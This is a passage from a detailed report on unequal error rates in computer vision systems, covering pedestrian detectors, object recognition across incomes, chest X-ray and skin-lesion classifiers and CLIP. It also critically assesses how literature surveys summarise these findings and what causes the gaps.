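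The 11-point gap in the second row is the study's main result. It appears only under the strict rule, so the detectors were finding darker-skinned people about as reliably as lighter-skinned people but drawing less accurate boxes around them. An inaccurate box can make a car misjudge a person's distance, but that is much less dangerous than failing to detect the person.

Even that gap is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would require about 4,000 darker-skinned people and 12,000 lighter-skinned ones. The larger set in their appendix is a better test. It uses BDD100K's training images, which the detectors had not seen because they were trained on a different collection. The gap disappeared on this set, but returned at 3.5 points when the researchers excluded people who were partly hidden.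 Excluding them is reasonable, because they are hard to detect and may be more common in one group. But the researchers thought of it only after the larger set gave an unexpected result, which makes the 3.5-point gap less convincing.

Other papers have since misreported the finding. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites Wilson and colleagues as finding 2.8 per cent lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. In the night images, scores were higher for darker-skinned people (50.8) than for lighter-skinned people (43.3), although the images included only 15 darker-skinned people. The 2.8 figure matches one detector's result for day and night images combined.

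Few other studies of skin tone in object detection could be used to check Wilson and colleagues' results. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) lists only theirs under that topic.

### Two findings from one study, only one of which lasted

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. They labelled gender and age themselves but took their 3,513 skin tone labels from Wilson and colleagues' larger set, so the two studies' results on skin tone concern the same people. The paper was first titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* and finally *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

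The first version reported that detectors' miss rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. The revision put the difference at 0.44 points. The next table shows where the change came from. The later figures cover only dry weather, so the comparison is approximate.

| Detector | Lighter skin missed, first version (%) | Darker skin missed, first version (%) | Lighter skin missed, later version (%) | Darker skin missed, later version (%) |
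|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1 | 38.8 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| RetinaNet | 10.8 | 38.8 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ALFNet | 42.6 | 44.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 |
| CSP | 61.4 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 57.0 |
| MGAN | 52.9 | 54.9 | 44.7 | 47.8 |
| PRNet | 59.7 | 59.4 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Average | 31.1 | 38.6 | 25.5 | 25.9 |

YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for almost the whole gap. Across the other six detectors, the average difference in the first version was about 0.2 points. Two different detectors also missed exactly the same share of darker-skinned people, 38.78 per cent, which is odd. The most likely explanation is that the researchers made a mistake when they first ran or scored the general-purpose detectors, the top four in the table. Those detectors' miss rates for children also changed between versions, while the rates for the four pedestrian-specific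 detectors stayed the same to two decimal places.

The corrected averages are close partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, while the pedestrian-specific ones missed darker-skinned people more often, by up to 4 points. Anyone choosing a detector therefore needs the figures for that detector. The public mostly saw the earlier figure, through press coverage such as King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, which gives the skin tone gap as just over 7.5 per cent.

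The finding on children held up in the revision. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 19.7 percentage points in the first version and 20.1 in the revision. Faster R-CNN, among the most accurate, missed about 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children. Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap this large across four separate collections. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandao (2019) had already found higher miss rates for children with all 24 of the older methods he tested, on a different set of images.

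Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size, since both children and missed pedestrians tend to occupy small bounding boxes. This explanation does not make the gap less dangerous, because a child stepping off the kerb is smaller than an adult at the same distance.

The results for women depended on the lighting. In the first version, ALFNet missed about 24.5 per cent of both women and men during the day, but 63 per cent of women and 57 per cent of men at night.

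Khoshkdahan and colleagues' study is much larger, with 194,909 pedestrians in European cities, but it sorts people by pose. Detectors more often missed people seen from the side or standing with their legs together and their arms straight. The side view matters most for safety because it is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. Pose could also distort demographic comparisons if, for example, the children in a dataset stand still more often than the adults.

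All these studies tested research software on single pictures. A self-driving car's cameras record a pedestrian in many successive frames, and the car may also have radar or laser sensors, so a miss rate of 26 per cent per picture does not mean that the car would fail to detect a quarter of children.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

A vision system can also work badly for people because of what they own. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested commercial image-labelling services and a system of their own on Dollar Street, a collection of photos of everyday items such as soap, stoves and toothbrushes. The photos come from 264 homes in 54 countries, and the collection records each household's income. The researchers counted an answer as correct if any of a system's five best guesses matched the object.

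All the systems were worse at recognizing items from poorer homes. The error rate was about 10 percentage points higher for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. Accuracy was about 15 to 20 points higher on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. One cause was that the same kind of object can look different in different places. Soap from a British home came in a pump bottle, while soap from Nepal was a bar, for which the systems made guesses such as "cheese" and "bread". Another cause was context, since a toothbrush is harder to recognize when it isn't shown in a bathroom.

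The effects of poverty on object recognition are hard to separate from those of photographic conditions, because homes with little electric light give darker pictures. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Laura Gustafson and colleagues (2023) labelled the Dollar Street images for features such as lighting. Gaps in recognition performance were most closely associated with differences in texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting. So some of the deficit comes from the conditions in which people took the pictures, but it still affects people who use their phones in those conditions.

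Megan Richards and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 100 models on household objects from around the world and found differences of 7 to 20 points between regions, even for recent models. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. The gap can grow even when accuracy rises everywhere, if it rises fastest in Europe and North America. A higher score on a standard benchmark is therefore poor evidence of equal performance.

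### Finding and labelling people

FACET, which Gustafson and colleagues at Meta released in 2023, tests how well models find people and name what they are doing. It has about 32,000 images showing 50,000 people in 52 roles, such as nurse, guitarist or skateboarder. Trained annotators drew a box around each person and recorded apparent age group, gender presentation, hair type and skin tone on the Monk scale.

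In Meta's first tests, detectors had more trouble detecting people whose skin looked darker, especially if they also had coily hair. Models classified some roles more accurately for one gender than the other. Annotators judged skin tone, hair type and gender from the pictures, whereas the FHIBE dataset relies more on self-reports.

A newer detector, YOLO11, seems to have done better. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) checked it on FACET and another labelled set before using it to count people in a huge collection of web images. It found most people, and its performance did not differ systematically by gender or race. Their own gender classifier was right on 90 per cent of FACET images and 95 per cent of the other set's, a difference they attribute partly to possible mistakes in FACET's labels. When software is this accurate, labelling errors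 can be as large as the gap a researcher is trying to measure.

### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray classifier labels an image with the diseases it detects, or with "no finding". For *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-Served Patient Populations* (2021), Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained classifiers on three large American collections of chest X-rays. They counted how often patients with a disease received "no finding", an error that could lead to a sick person going home untreated.

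The rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Some combined groups, such as Hispanic women, had even higher rates.

Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms. This resembles the pattern in face matching when one group's scores are shifted and the system uses the same threshold for everyone. A classifier could rank Black patients from healthy to ill as well as it ranks white patients and still wrongly label more of them as healthy. In that case, the choice of threshold would matter as much as how the network was trained.

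In a published reply, Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker (2022) argued that the data could not show whether the classifiers were biased. The groups differed in age and in how common each disease was. The disease labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the classifiers were judged against those labels even where the software was wrong. If the software makes more mistakes for one group, a perfect classifier would appear biased. This objection weakens the claim that the classifiers are biased more than it weakens the warning about using them, because a hospital would still have to find out which patients a classifier was wrongly marking as healthy.

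Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* that networks could be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists had not thought possible. For X-rays, the area under the curve was between 0.91 and 0.99. This is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave only 0.55, and the networks still did well on images so heavily filtered that people could see almost nothing in them.

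Software that can predict race from an X-ray could learn to use race as a clue to disease, even if race is deleted from the patient's record. Predicting race correctly is not an error gap, since it harms nobody by itself. William Lotter (2024) later showed that technical settings, such as how the X-ray was cropped and its contrast adjusted, influence these predictions, so at least part of the signal may come from the equipment and how staff used it.

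The gaps have persisted in newer kinds of model. In 2025 a team led by Yuzhe Yang compared CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their reports, with qualified radiologists. CheXzero underdiagnosed marginalized groups more than the radiologists did, and Black women were among the worst affected.

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) also examines whether models remain fair when they are moved between hospitals. X-ray models were trained to have small gaps in error rates between groups, then tested on data from elsewhere. Models that were fair in the original setting often had large gaps in the new one, so picking the fairest model at the first hospital was a poor way to get the fairest one at the second. Patients, machines and disease rates differ between hospitals, so a hospital has to repeat the test on its own patients, even if the supplier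 reported its results honestly.

### Skin disease

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three programs that distinguish malignant from benign growths. They assembled 656 pictures from 570 patients at Stanford, with similar numbers showing light, medium and dark skin. Every diagnosis came from a biopsy, which makes the labels unusually reliable.

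All three models did much worse than their original publications had reported, and worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57 on the darkest. Another had 0.50 on the darkest skin, which is no better than chance.

These figures are rough because there were only about 50 malignant cases at each end of the scale. The set also consists of growths that doctors thought worth a biopsy, which are harder to judge than an average mole. Neither problem would obviously make software look more accurate on light skin. Dermatologists who viewed the same images were also less accurate on dark skin. Their judgements often serve as training labels, so software can learn their mistakes.

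A more recent test shows that the size of the gap depends on how skin tones are grouped. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) compared three networks using three skin tone groups and then six. With six groups, the largest gap in the share of cases correctly detected rose from 26.0 to 35.3 percentage points for one network and from 9.9 to 20.4 for another, although the networks had not changed. The three broad groups may have hidden poor results for the darkest skin tones, but some of the increase may be due to chance because the six groups are smaller.

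### Models that combine images and text

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, having trained it on 400 million pictures and their captions. CLIP measures how well a picture fits a piece of text. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a list of labels, and the output is the label that best fits the picture. This needs no further training, but the result depends heavily on the list.

In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI had CLIP classify face photographs from FairFace. The possible labels included ordinary ones for race and gender, as well as "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP put 4.9 per cent of the faces in a non-human category. The rate was about 14 per cent for Black people and below 8 per cent for every other group.

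The pattern was different for crime labels, which CLIP assigned to 16.5 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women, and to about a quarter of white people but only 16 per cent of Black people. The test therefore shows a degrading association between Black faces and animals, but not a simple one between Black faces and crime. CLIP also gave crime labels to people under 20 unusually often, but the rate fell sharply when the researchers added "child" to the list. A forced choice among bad labels exaggerates how often a model would produce them in ordinary use, though it can still show which group gets the worst labels.

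Abeba Birhane and colleagues then examined whether more training data would help. In 2023 they found that the rate of hateful text was nearly 12 per cent higher in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures, than in the earlier LAION-400M. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), they tested 14 models trained on these collections, using studio portraits of volunteers. Using studio portraits removes most differences in clothing and background.

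In one study, training on more data made models less likely to choose an ape label. The probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65 per cent for Black men and 69 per cent for Latino men in the larger models, but fell by 20 and 47 per cent respectively in the smaller ones. The effect of more data therefore depended on both the label and the size of the model, though people often cite the study as showing that bigger datasets make models more racist.

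Girrbach and colleagues used automatic labels for nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M to check who appears in pictures whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict. Black people were over-represented by 51 per cent and men by 57 per cent, while white and East Asian people were under-represented by 22 per cent. A caption about a crime may belong to a picture of a victim or a judge, so these figures show which groups appear alongside crime-related words, not which are accused of crimes. They also depend on guesses at ethnicity, on which two human annotators agreed only moderately.

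A straight-line fit based on how often a caption word such as "sailor" appears with men or women explained roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in CLIP's gender associations for such words. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

Newer models can answer questions about a picture and recommend what to do. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, asked such models whether a car should stop for a pedestrian. Their precedent was an American study of human drivers, in which Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer for drivers to give way.

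Their cleaner experiment used text alone. They took 3,157 written descriptions of a person about to cross and changed only the words for that person. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92 per cent of pedestrians of unstated gender but 61 per cent of women, and for only about 10 per cent of people described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95 per cent of paralysed people and almost everyone else. GPT-4o's stopping rates mostly differed very little between groups, by about half a percentage point for religion.

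The experiment with real street images is harder to interpret. No two photographs differ only in the pedestrian's ethnicity, so the researchers grouped pedestrians by each model's own guess at their skin tone or ethnicity. They kept only the scenes in which the model had already answered that the person meant to cross and that the car needed to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL then chose to stop for 7 per cent of people it classified as having fair skin and none it classified as having very dark skin. SPHINX, by contrast, stopped more often for people it classified as Black (20 per cent) than for those it classified as white (10 per cent).

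These gaps may partly reflect lighting, because a model may guess "very dark" when someone is standing in shadow, where it would also be more likely to overlook them. The low stopping rates are the more basic problem. The median rate across groups was between 1 and 30 per cent, in scenes where the same model had just answered that stopping was necessary.

The models in the image test had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, small enough to run in a car, so the results are weak evidence about the far larger commercial models of 2026. GPT-4o was left out because it refused to guess the pedestrians' gender or ethnicity. Such refusals protect people in photographs from unwanted guesses, but they also prevent audits that depend on those guesses. Outside testers then need images of people who have reported their own gender and ethnicity.

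### Errors and associations need different tests

Each picture has a right answer, so failing to detect a child, labelling soap as cheese and judging a sick patient healthy are all errors. Testers can compare the rates of these errors between groups, as they do in face matching. Equal rates are a sensible goal, as long as developers don't achieve them by making the software worse for the group it serves best.

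The label "criminal" is different because a face can't show whether someone has committed a crime. A model that gave the label to 10 per cent of every group would pass a test of equal rates but still insult the people it labelled. The useful measures are how often the model produces the label at all and whether its output changes when only the person changes. Studio portraits approximate that comparison, and Yoldas and colleagues' edited descriptions achieve it exactly.

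*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measures the gender and skin tone of the people that Google's and OpenAI's image generators draw when the prompt specifies neither. No single picture of "a person" can be wrong, so a tester has to examine many pictures and decide what mixture would be fair. The tester could use the world's population, the population of the user's country or an even split as the standard, and the result depends on that choice.

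Some results involve both a wrong answer and a possible learned association. Labelling a Black person "gorilla" is an error by any standard, but counting it as equal to confusing a nurse with a doctor misses why it matters. Failing to stop for a paralysed pedestrian is also a wrong answer that may come from a learned association. Gichoya and colleagues' result is neither, because recognizing race on an X-ray is an ability. Testing whether that ability does any harm requires a separate check of the diagnoses.

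## What the surveys of the research say and how to read them

People who want to know whether the results of single tests are typical will probably turn to a literature survey, in which researchers sort and describe the published work on a subject. Many claims about unfair systems also come from surveys, because citing one survey is easier than reading the dozens of papers behind it.

### What a survey can establish

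A survey organizes measurements from other people's tests, so its conclusions are only as good as those tests. It can also show where results across the field agree and what nobody has studied.

Most surveys of unequal errors are narrative, which means that experts describe the papers they know and consider important. A systematic review is stricter. The reviewers fix their search terms and selection rules beforehand and report how many papers they rejected, so another team could repeat the search. A meta-analysis goes further and combines the results into one estimate. If study *i* finds that one group's false match rate is rᵢ times another's, the usual method averages the logarithms of the ratios:

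$$\ln \hat r=\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2}$$

Here sᵢ is the standard error of ln rᵢ, so precise studies count for more.

The calculation makes sense only if the studies measured the same thing. In the bell-curve example at the start of this report, the same algorithm gave one group about 3, 7 or 10 times as many false matches as another, depending on the threshold. If three laboratories had each used a different one of those thresholds and measured equally precisely, a meta-analysis would give a ratio of about 6, which is not the correct ratio at any of the three thresholds.

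None of the surveys below pools error rates in this way. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) lists only one meta-analysis among the studies it covers, by Yui Man Lui and colleagues (2009), who mainly examined how far 25 earlier studies agreed. Nearly all of the 25 had found older people easier to recognize than younger ones, but they showed no consistent difference between men and women and led to no clear conclusion about race. All of them predate deep learning, so they are weak evidence about current software.

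"Survey" can also mean a questionnaire. When Rathgeb and colleagues write that "experts agree", they are partly summarizing the answers of 27 people, out of more than 120 who registered for two workshops in March 2021. Such answers show what specialists believed at the time, but they can't establish the size of a gap in error rates.

### What the main surveys cover

Two much-cited general surveys cover demographic bias only briefly. Wang and Deng (2018), in *Deep Face Recognition*, review network designs, training methods and datasets. In the 2018 version, they don't mention demographic bias in their stated aims, but a later version has passages on unbalanced training data and ways to correct for it, so citations need to specify the version.

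Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, cover applications ranging from parole decisions to job advertisements. They provide useful terms for types of bias, such as "representation bias", which comes from how people define and sample a population, and "evaluation bias", which comes from an unsuitable benchmark. Their evidence on vision is thin. They write that face software in digital cameras "overpredicts Asians as blinking", but cite only a *Time* magazine article about a family whose new camera kept reporting blinks when nobody had blinked. The complaint is believable, but it doesn't provide an error rate, and it concerns blink detection rather than face recognition.

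Three surveys concentrate on biometrics. Drozdowski and colleagues cover faces, fingerprints, irises, palms and finger veins. Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, in *Racial Bias within Face Recognition*, go through the recognition process stage by stage. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, cover only face matching and focus mainly on race and gender.

Other surveys deal with images more broadly. Simone Fabbrizzi and colleagues (2022) review bias in visual datasets and offer a checklist for people who collect them. Otávio Parraga and colleagues review methods for making neural networks fairer, for pictures and text, so their survey is not a good source for the size of error gaps. Dehdashtian and colleagues cover most of computer vision, but they define bias widely. They include experiments in which the "protected attribute" is whether a picture is in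 colour or greyscale, or what scene appears behind an action. A method they list as reducing bias may therefore never have been tried on people.

In medicine, Zikang Xu and colleagues published a systematic review of fairness in medical image analysis in 2024. An earlier review by Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) shows that a systematic search can reveal how often studies leave out information, which a narrative survey usually can't. They found 70 studies of software for diagnosing skin disease from pictures. Only 14 described the race or ethnicity of patients in any of their datasets, and only 7 gave any information about skin tone. For most of this software, outsiders could not have worked out whether error rates differed between groups.

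| Survey | How it sorts the research | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Face Recognition*, later version | By part of the system, with bias under training data | Unbalanced data make accuracy unequal |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | By type of bias, definition of fairness and field | Data and algorithms can each cause unfairness |
| Drozdowski and colleagues | By body part, task and demographic attribute | Most gaps depend on the algorithm, but women and young children often fare worse |
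| Fabbrizzi and colleagues | By selection, framing and labelling of images | No dataset is free of bias |
| Parraga and colleagues | By type of debiasing method | Many methods exist, but open problems remain |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | By vision task and attribute | Much work targets general image features rather than one task |
| Yucer and colleagues | By stage of face recognition | Current remedies have limits at every stage |
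| Kotwal and Marcel | By cause, dataset, measure and remedy | Balanced training data help but are not enough |
| Xu and colleagues | By whether a study measures or reduces unfairness | Fairness in medical imaging remains unsolved |

Drozdowski and colleagues' survey has one table of 54 entries on measuring bias, 39 of them on faces, and another of 28 on reducing it. Kotwal and Marcel's survey has 44 entries on causes, covering about 35 studies because some appear under two headings, and 40 entries on remedies. Neither team describes how it searched the literature or which papers it left out, so readers can't infer that a missing paper was weak or that a listed one was checked.

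### Where the surveys agree and disagree

| Question | Broad agreement | Disagreement or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more errors? | Women, in most studies of face matching, and very young children | Which ethnic groups do worst, which varies with the software |
| What causes the gaps? | Unbalanced training data contribute | Whether training data or differences in appearance matter more |
| What reduces them? | Several kinds of method narrow gaps on benchmarks | Whether this lowers overall accuracy |
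| Which groups are missing? | Few studies cover combined groups | Children get attention in some surveys, and disability almost none |
| Which tasks are missing? | Few studies cover searches of a database | Few cover surveillance-quality pictures |

The disagreement about causes partly reflects a change over time. In the later version of *Deep Face Recognition*, Wang and Deng write that the shortage of some groups in popular datasets "inevitably causes" models to reproduce the imbalance. But two of their tables don't fit this claim well. In one, African faces make up 11 to 16 per cent of three widely used training sets, and Indian faces only 2 to 4 per cent. In the other, all four academic models were more accurate on Indian faces than on African faces, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Unless the African test pairs were harder, a group's share of the training data can't be the whole explanation.

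Drozdowski and colleagues found no evidence that any race is inherently harder to recognize, and suggest that the country where developers built the software matters more, presumably because of the training data. They also suggest that the higher error rates for women come from make-up, hair that covers part of the face, and cameras set at the height of an average man.

By 2025 Kotwal and Marcel were putting much more weight on hairstyle, facial hair and make-up. They warn that blaming a gap on demographics may be misleading if these differences account for it. This is good advice for an engineer looking for a cause, but a passport gate that rejects people whose hair covers their forehead still works worse for women if many women wear their hair that way.

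Kotwal and Marcel report that methods for reducing a gap have usually lowered overall accuracy. Some newer methods avoid this loss, but often by adding parts to the network, so a larger system is being compared with a smaller one. The experts whom Rathgeb and colleagues consulted believed that fairness and accuracy go together. Both can be right. More accurate products tend to have smaller absolute gaps, but adding a fairness goal to the training of a given network can make it less accurate.

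### Groups and tasks that the surveys hardly cover

The main tables of Drozdowski and colleagues, Kotwal and Marcel, and Dehdashtian and colleagues don't include disability as an attribute. The closest discussion is a passage in Drozdowski and colleagues on glasses and contact lenses, which lower the quality of iris scans. Short-sightedness is especially common in East Asia, so an iris scanner that works poorly with lenses could disadvantage East Asians simply because more of them wear lenses. None of the three surveys has a comparable passage on people with facial paralysis, burns or Down's syndrome, although a computer vision system could easily make errors on their faces.

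The surveys differ in how much they cover children. Drozdowski and colleagues list five studies of children's faces. Most found poor accuracy, and one found girls easier to recognize than boys, the reverse of the usual result for adults. Kotwal and Marcel leave out most research on age because ageing changes a face over time and has its own literature. Someone assessing a system for schools would therefore learn more from the older survey, by Drozdowski and colleagues, than from the newer one.

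Kotwal and Marcel give combined groups their own heading, but two of the nine entries under it concern a single attribute, age in one and gender in the other. They also note that most remedies target one attribute at a time, and that it is usually unclear whether narrowing a gender gap widens an ethnic one.

The most serious gap in the tasks studied is database searches, because police mostly use those. The table in Drozdowski and colleagues' survey lists 32 studies of face matching, only 5 of which include searches. Five years later, Kotwal and Marcel still described searches as "comparatively under-explored".

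### How NIST's results changed on the way into the surveys

Surveys of face matching rely heavily on NIST's 2019 demographic study, and readers often see its results only secondhand. The next table compares several accounts with what NIST found. One account is from the background section of a research paper, *SensitiveLoss* (2020), which cites NIST's ongoing test rather than the 2019 study.

| Account | False matches | False non-matches |
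|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2019 study | Rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100, and were high for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia | Rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3, and the order of the groups depended on the photographs |
| Drozdowski and colleagues | Differed by "two to three orders of magnitude" | Usually differed by less than a factor of 3 |
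| Kotwal and Marcel | Higher for women, children and elderly people | Higher for Black, East Asian and Native American people |
| *SensitiveLoss* | More than twice as high for Black women as for white men with all but two of 167 algorithms, and up to 40 times with some | Not mentioned |

Drozdowski and colleagues correctly report that false matches vary more between groups than false non-matches do. The factor of 100 to 1,000 they give for false matches fits extreme comparisons, such as Somali women with Polish women, better than the usual gap. They warn in a footnote that the summary is very rough, but people who repeat the figure will probably leave the warning out.

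Kotwal and Marcel's version is more misleading. NIST's mugshot results support the part about Native Americans and partly support the part about Asians. For Black people, the mugshot results show the reverse, and only the lower-quality border photos fit the claim.

The sentence also leaves out the largest racial gaps, which were in false matches. In good photographs, the main risk to a Black person is being mistaken for someone else, which is the more dangerous error in a police search, but a reader would conclude that the main risk is being locked out. Kotwal and Marcel do mention extra false matches among Asian and American Indian people elsewhere in the same survey, but a reader who found only the first passage would miss this.

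They also put the sentence in a section on training data and describe the affected groups as "under-represented". NIST didn't investigate causes, so its study can't show that under-representation produced the errors, even if that explanation is plausible.

### Weaknesses that the surveys share

Many studies may use the same few sets of photographs. Of the 40 remedies in Kotwal and Marcel's table, 18 were tested on Racial Faces in the Wild, the celebrity pairs described earlier. Of the 35 or so studies of causes, 13 used MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style pictures. One common version of MORPH has more than 46,000 images of men and about 8,500 of women, and a later version has labels only for Black and white people. If the lighting or the choice of people in MORPH is unusual, all 13 studies share the problem, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

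Surveys also include results from old software. Kotwal and Marcel cite experiments from 2011 and 2012 among their evidence on causes, though they warn that the 2011 result may not apply to deep learning. In the older survey, by Drozdowski and colleagues, three early table entries report that algorithms did better on Asian faces, while later entries report the lowest accuracy for Asian women and more false matches for Asian people. Counting the entries on each side would be pointless, because the software, the photographs and the measure of error may all have changed, and a one-line summary doesn't show which of them reversed the result.

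Several surveys mix face classification with face matching. Dehdashtian and colleagues file Gender Shades under face recognition, and Mehrabi and colleagues cite it as evidence about "facial recognition systems". Drozdowski and colleagues are more careful to list the task in a separate column of their table, and they point out that nobody could use the Gender Shades collection to test matching because it has only one picture of each person.

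Kotwal and Marcel exclude classification from their scope but use an IBM study of gender classifiers as evidence on matching. They also contradict themselves about its result, saying in one passage that it found the cause to be facial structure rather than skin tone, and in another that it found both to be causes. The first account matches the study's conclusion. At least five of the survey's 40 remedies, as the survey describes them, concern another task or don't address demographic gaps directly.

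Problems caused by different thresholds are harder to spot. Kotwal and Marcel write that most studies use a single threshold for everybody, but Linghu and colleagues report that most academic papers set a separate one for each group. They may have different sets of papers in mind, and neither gives a count. Without a count, readers can't assume that two gaps in the same survey are comparable.

The last problem is that researchers and journals probably prefer positive results. Of the 54 entries on measuring bias in Drozdowski and colleagues' table, only one has the summary "No statistically significant biases detected". It is a study of finger veins by Drozdowski's own team. Perhaps gaps are that common, but a study that checks sex, race and age separately, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, has about a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one gap when there are none. If teams that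 find no gaps tend not to publish, readers will mostly see studies that report them.

The same pressure affects remedies, since few people publish a method that failed. Kotwal and Marcel's table includes two of their own methods, which is normal in a small field but gives them an interest in the subject's success. NIST's large tests are a useful check because NIST reports on the algorithms that developers submit whether or not they show a gap.

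### How to use a survey

A survey is most useful for finding the right test. The later version of *Deep Face Recognition* claims that error rates differ by up to 12 per cent between the racial groups with the best and worst results, and checking that claim takes six steps.

1. **Find the original test.** The reference leads to Wang, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Racial Faces in the Wild*. Wang and Deng also wrote the survey, so its repetition of the figure is not independent support.

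2. **Check the date and the systems.** The test covered four commercial services and four academic models as they were in 2019 or earlier. The companies have had years to replace them.

3. **Check the task.** It was one-to-one matching of celebrity photographs. The figure therefore says nothing about gender classification, and little about searches of a police database.

4. **Find out what the number measures, and at what threshold.** The figure is a difference in accuracy, with false matches and false non-matches mixed together. The widest gap was in Baidu's service, which judged 90.3 per cent of Asian pairs correctly and 78.0 per cent of African pairs. That is a difference of 12.3 percentage points, and the error rate more than doubled. Amazon's widest gap was 5.6 points. The source supports 12 points as the largest gap among eight systems. It doesn't support 12 points as a typical gap,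 or as the gap at a strict security threshold.

5. **Check the group labels.** Some of the labels came from face classification software, and no group is divided by sex, so a high error rate for African women could be hidden in the average.

6. **Look for a newer test of the same kind.** For matching at a strict threshold, that means NIST's running table, with the exact product and version if they are there. A later date isn't enough. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, from March 2026, uses the same celebrity pairs, but it tests nine general models that answer questions about pictures. Its results can't show whether the face-matching services of 2019 have improved.

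## Why error rates differ: testing the proposed causes

NIST measured large gaps in error rates in 2019 but did not analyze their causes. Other researchers have tested four main explanations: too few people from some groups in the training data, cameras that record dark skin poorly, differences in hair and make-up, and faces that look more alike within some groups.

To help distinguish the proposed causes, researchers can retrain a network on different people and test it on the same photographs, or keep the network and change the test photographs. A gap that comes from the training data should change only when the network is retrained, and one that comes from hair or lighting only when the test photographs change.

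Many of the experiments report d-prime, the distance between the averages of two sets of scores, measured in standard deviations. In the bell-curve example at the start of this report, a d-prime of 0.5 between two groups' different-person scores gave one group about seven times as many false matches as the other.

### Too few faces to learn from

The most popular explanation is that developers train networks on too few people from some groups. Suppose a training set contains photographs of 80,000 white people and 800 Black people. The network has to learn many fine differences between faces to tell the white people apart, but a few coarse differences may be enough to separate the Black people. Once they are well separated, further training changes the network little in this respect. When the finished system compares thousands of Black people who were not in the training set, the coarse differences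 are not enough to distinguish them all, and the network produces similar lists of numbers for different people. The hypothesis predicts extra false matches in groups the network rarely saw, even in excellent photographs. The low false match rates for East Asian faces in some algorithms developed in China fit this prediction.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested the idea directly by training networks on one group at a time, from a dataset with 7,000 people in each of four groups. They then tested the networks on pairs of celebrity photos from Racial Faces in the Wild. The table gives the percentage of pairs that ArcFace networks classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

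| Trained only on | African pairs | Asian pairs | Caucasian pairs | Indian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African faces | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian faces | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian faces | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian faces | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

Each network did best on the group it had trained on. The same was true in 11 of the 12 other combinations of training method and group, so the faces in the training set affect performance.

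The pattern is less consistent when different networks are compared on the same test group. The networks trained on Caucasian or African faces outperformed the Asian-trained network on Asian pairs and the Indian-trained network on Indian pairs, so how much a network sees of a group cannot be the only factor. Gwilliam and colleagues point out that Asian and Indian faces fill more of the image in the training set than in the test set, which may have made those photographs less useful for training.

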